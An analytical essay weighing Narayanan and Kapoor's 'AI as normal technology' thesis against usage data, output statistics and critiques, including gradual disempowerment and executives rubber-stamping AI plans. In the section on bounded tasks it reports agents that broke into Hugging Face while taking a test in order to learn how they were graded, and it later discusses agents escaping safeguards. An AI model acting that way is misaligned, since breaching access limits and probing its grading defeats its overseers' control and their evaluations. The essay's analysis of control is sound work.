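People also contributed by knowing their subject. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users who seemed expert in the task and about 5 for novices. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Anthropic got these rates by comparing sessions of similar type and value, but people who know a subject may also differ in other ways. Coding experience mattered much less. On work that produced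 code, people in other occupations did nearly as well as software professionals.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people specify the work and AI carries it out. It also supports their claim that a person working with AI does better than one who leaves the work to the AI, provided the person has knowledge the AI lacks.

The percentages give every decision equal weight. If a session contained 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, the user would have made 3.5 of the planning decisions and 4 of the execution decisions, or 30% of the total. Whether 70% or 30% better describes how far the user was in charge depends on which decisions mattered. Deciding what counts as finished is a planning decision, and when Claude makes it, Claude sets the standard for its own work. Decisions are also hard to attribute. If Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes",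 either could reasonably be credited with the decision.

The larger gap is that the study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is directing the agent. Anthropic says the sessions it left out make up a substantial share of activity. If, hypothetically, those sessions contained as many planning decisions as the interactive ones, and people made only 10% of them, the human share across both kinds would be 40%. The argument depends on the real share, which nobody has published. An average over seven months also can't show whether people's share is falling.

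### More code, fewer products

In a study that MIT's business school described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. *We have to manage the AI revolution* (The Irish Times, 2026) relays a similar observation by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, that AI has increased the supply of apps without a corresponding rise in their use.

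Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern. If activity rises by 180%, to 2.8 times its old level, and releases rise to 1.3 times theirs, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before. Something after the coding stage is slowing releases. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller.

The figures don't show what that something is. Perhaps the extra code isn't worth releasing, or customers already have enough apps. Perhaps people are still testing the code and deciding what to ship, in which case they keep some control over it. But a firm can remove that check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, and the company merged many of the requests without human review. Even if AI adds little to output for years, that wouldn't show that people are in charge, because a firm can grow slowly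 while agents make its decisions.

### Whether slow adoption prevents anything

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often dispute their claim that AI adoption will be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim and five of their other theses, including the thesis that control without alignment is enough. A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting this too. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence for or against its claims.

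An objection that is harder to answer grants that adoption will be slow. Mounk raised a similar point when he interviewed Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), saying that a change on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal even if it takes decades. Suppose agents make 10% of a country's important business decisions today. They will make half of them in four years if their share rises by 10 percentage points a year, or in twenty years if it rises by 2. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment applies at either speed, so slow adoption is not evidence against it.

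Earlier in the interview, Narayanan said that people collectively have a lot of say in how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy. The extra sixteen years would give legislators time to pass laws and firms time to learn which controls work. That answers the objection if people use the time and still have the skills and bargaining power to act at the end of it. But a slow change can also be harder to resist, because a response may not seem urgent in any single year.

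Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to look that far ahead. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial world but not for computers. That limit is reasonable, but it means their essay offers no reassurance about what happens after the period it covers.

### The executive who always agrees

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions from an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The writer is unsure of this reading, and asks what people's minds will be for once machines do most of the thinking. An executive who approves whatever the AI recommends has only nominal control, even if she signs every decision.

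It is hard to tell from the outside whether this has happened. Suppose she has accepted all of the last 50 recommendations. If one in ten had been something she would have refused on a proper understanding, the chance of seeing none among 50 would be

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

So either the AI knows very well what she wants, or she isn't checking. Her record looks the same in both cases.

She could find out by changing the goal. If she says she would rather have fewer, better shops, and the next ten plans reflect that, she is directing the business even if she accepts every plan. If the plans still expand the chain and only describe it differently, she isn't. This fits Drexler's picture, in which people choose the goals and AI services work out how to achieve them. But she has to be able to tell whether the plans have changed or only their descriptions, and that could be difficult with a much better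 planner.

Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, but this doesn't answer the objection, because an executive can keep the right to decide and still find it too risky to use. If she overrules the AI and sales fall, her board will ask why, whereas if she had followed it, she could say that she took the best advice available.

### Bounded tasks and broad goals

A tool has a limited job, whereas a task like "Keep the shelves full and turn a profit" has no end date, and almost anything might help achieve it. Drexler questioned whether giving one agent such a broad task has any real advantage over dividing it among services. Narayanan and Kapoor call end-to-end automation an "ever-present temptation", but think the loss of legibility and control will make it risky enough to discourage firms.

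People who have run shops with AI have handed the work to a single system, partly as an experiment. This is tempting because a shopkeeper who divides her buying among eight services has to manage all eight.

A narrow task doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a bounded task, which was to take a test, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor they were trying to find out how they were being graded. This suggests that bounded goals don't make AI safe by themselves, and that agents also need outside limits, such as a network they can't get out of. Drexler proposed both bounded goals and restrictions on the information and resources each system receives.

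### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor's view can seem hard to refute. They say in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. They also say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. A failure of control should still count as evidence against the essay's prediction, even though the essay also recommends control and the failure can therefore look like a failure to take good advice.

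Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. They don't think this would be decisive, because many obstacles lie outside the AI systems. In August 2026 they argued that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though in *At a glance* they describe the evidence as early and drawn from two case studies. They expect that if their view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong.

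Forecasting would be an easier test. If AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat trained teams at predicting elections and wars, human judgement would add less to planning than the essay assumes. That would weaken the view without refuting it, since people could still choose the goals.

Failures of control would be more direct evidence, but what they show depends on their cause. If agents repeatedly got past limits that competent engineers had properly installed and tested, that would seriously weaken the claim that people can control AI from outside. An agent that escapes because nobody put basic safeguards in place shows that a company was careless. A long run of such cases would weaken a different claim, that the market will make firms careful.

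The most relevant evidence on whether AI stays a tool would be about who makes the decisions. Researchers would have to repeat Anthropic's measurement every year, include the sessions that nobody watches, and weight each decision by how much depends on it. If people made a shrinking share of the important planning decisions while their firms prospered, agents would also be taking over the work of specifying and controlling. Researchers would then have to check whether those firms could still change course. A firm could test this by telling its agents to drop a profitable line of business and seeing whether its staff could tell that the agents had done so.
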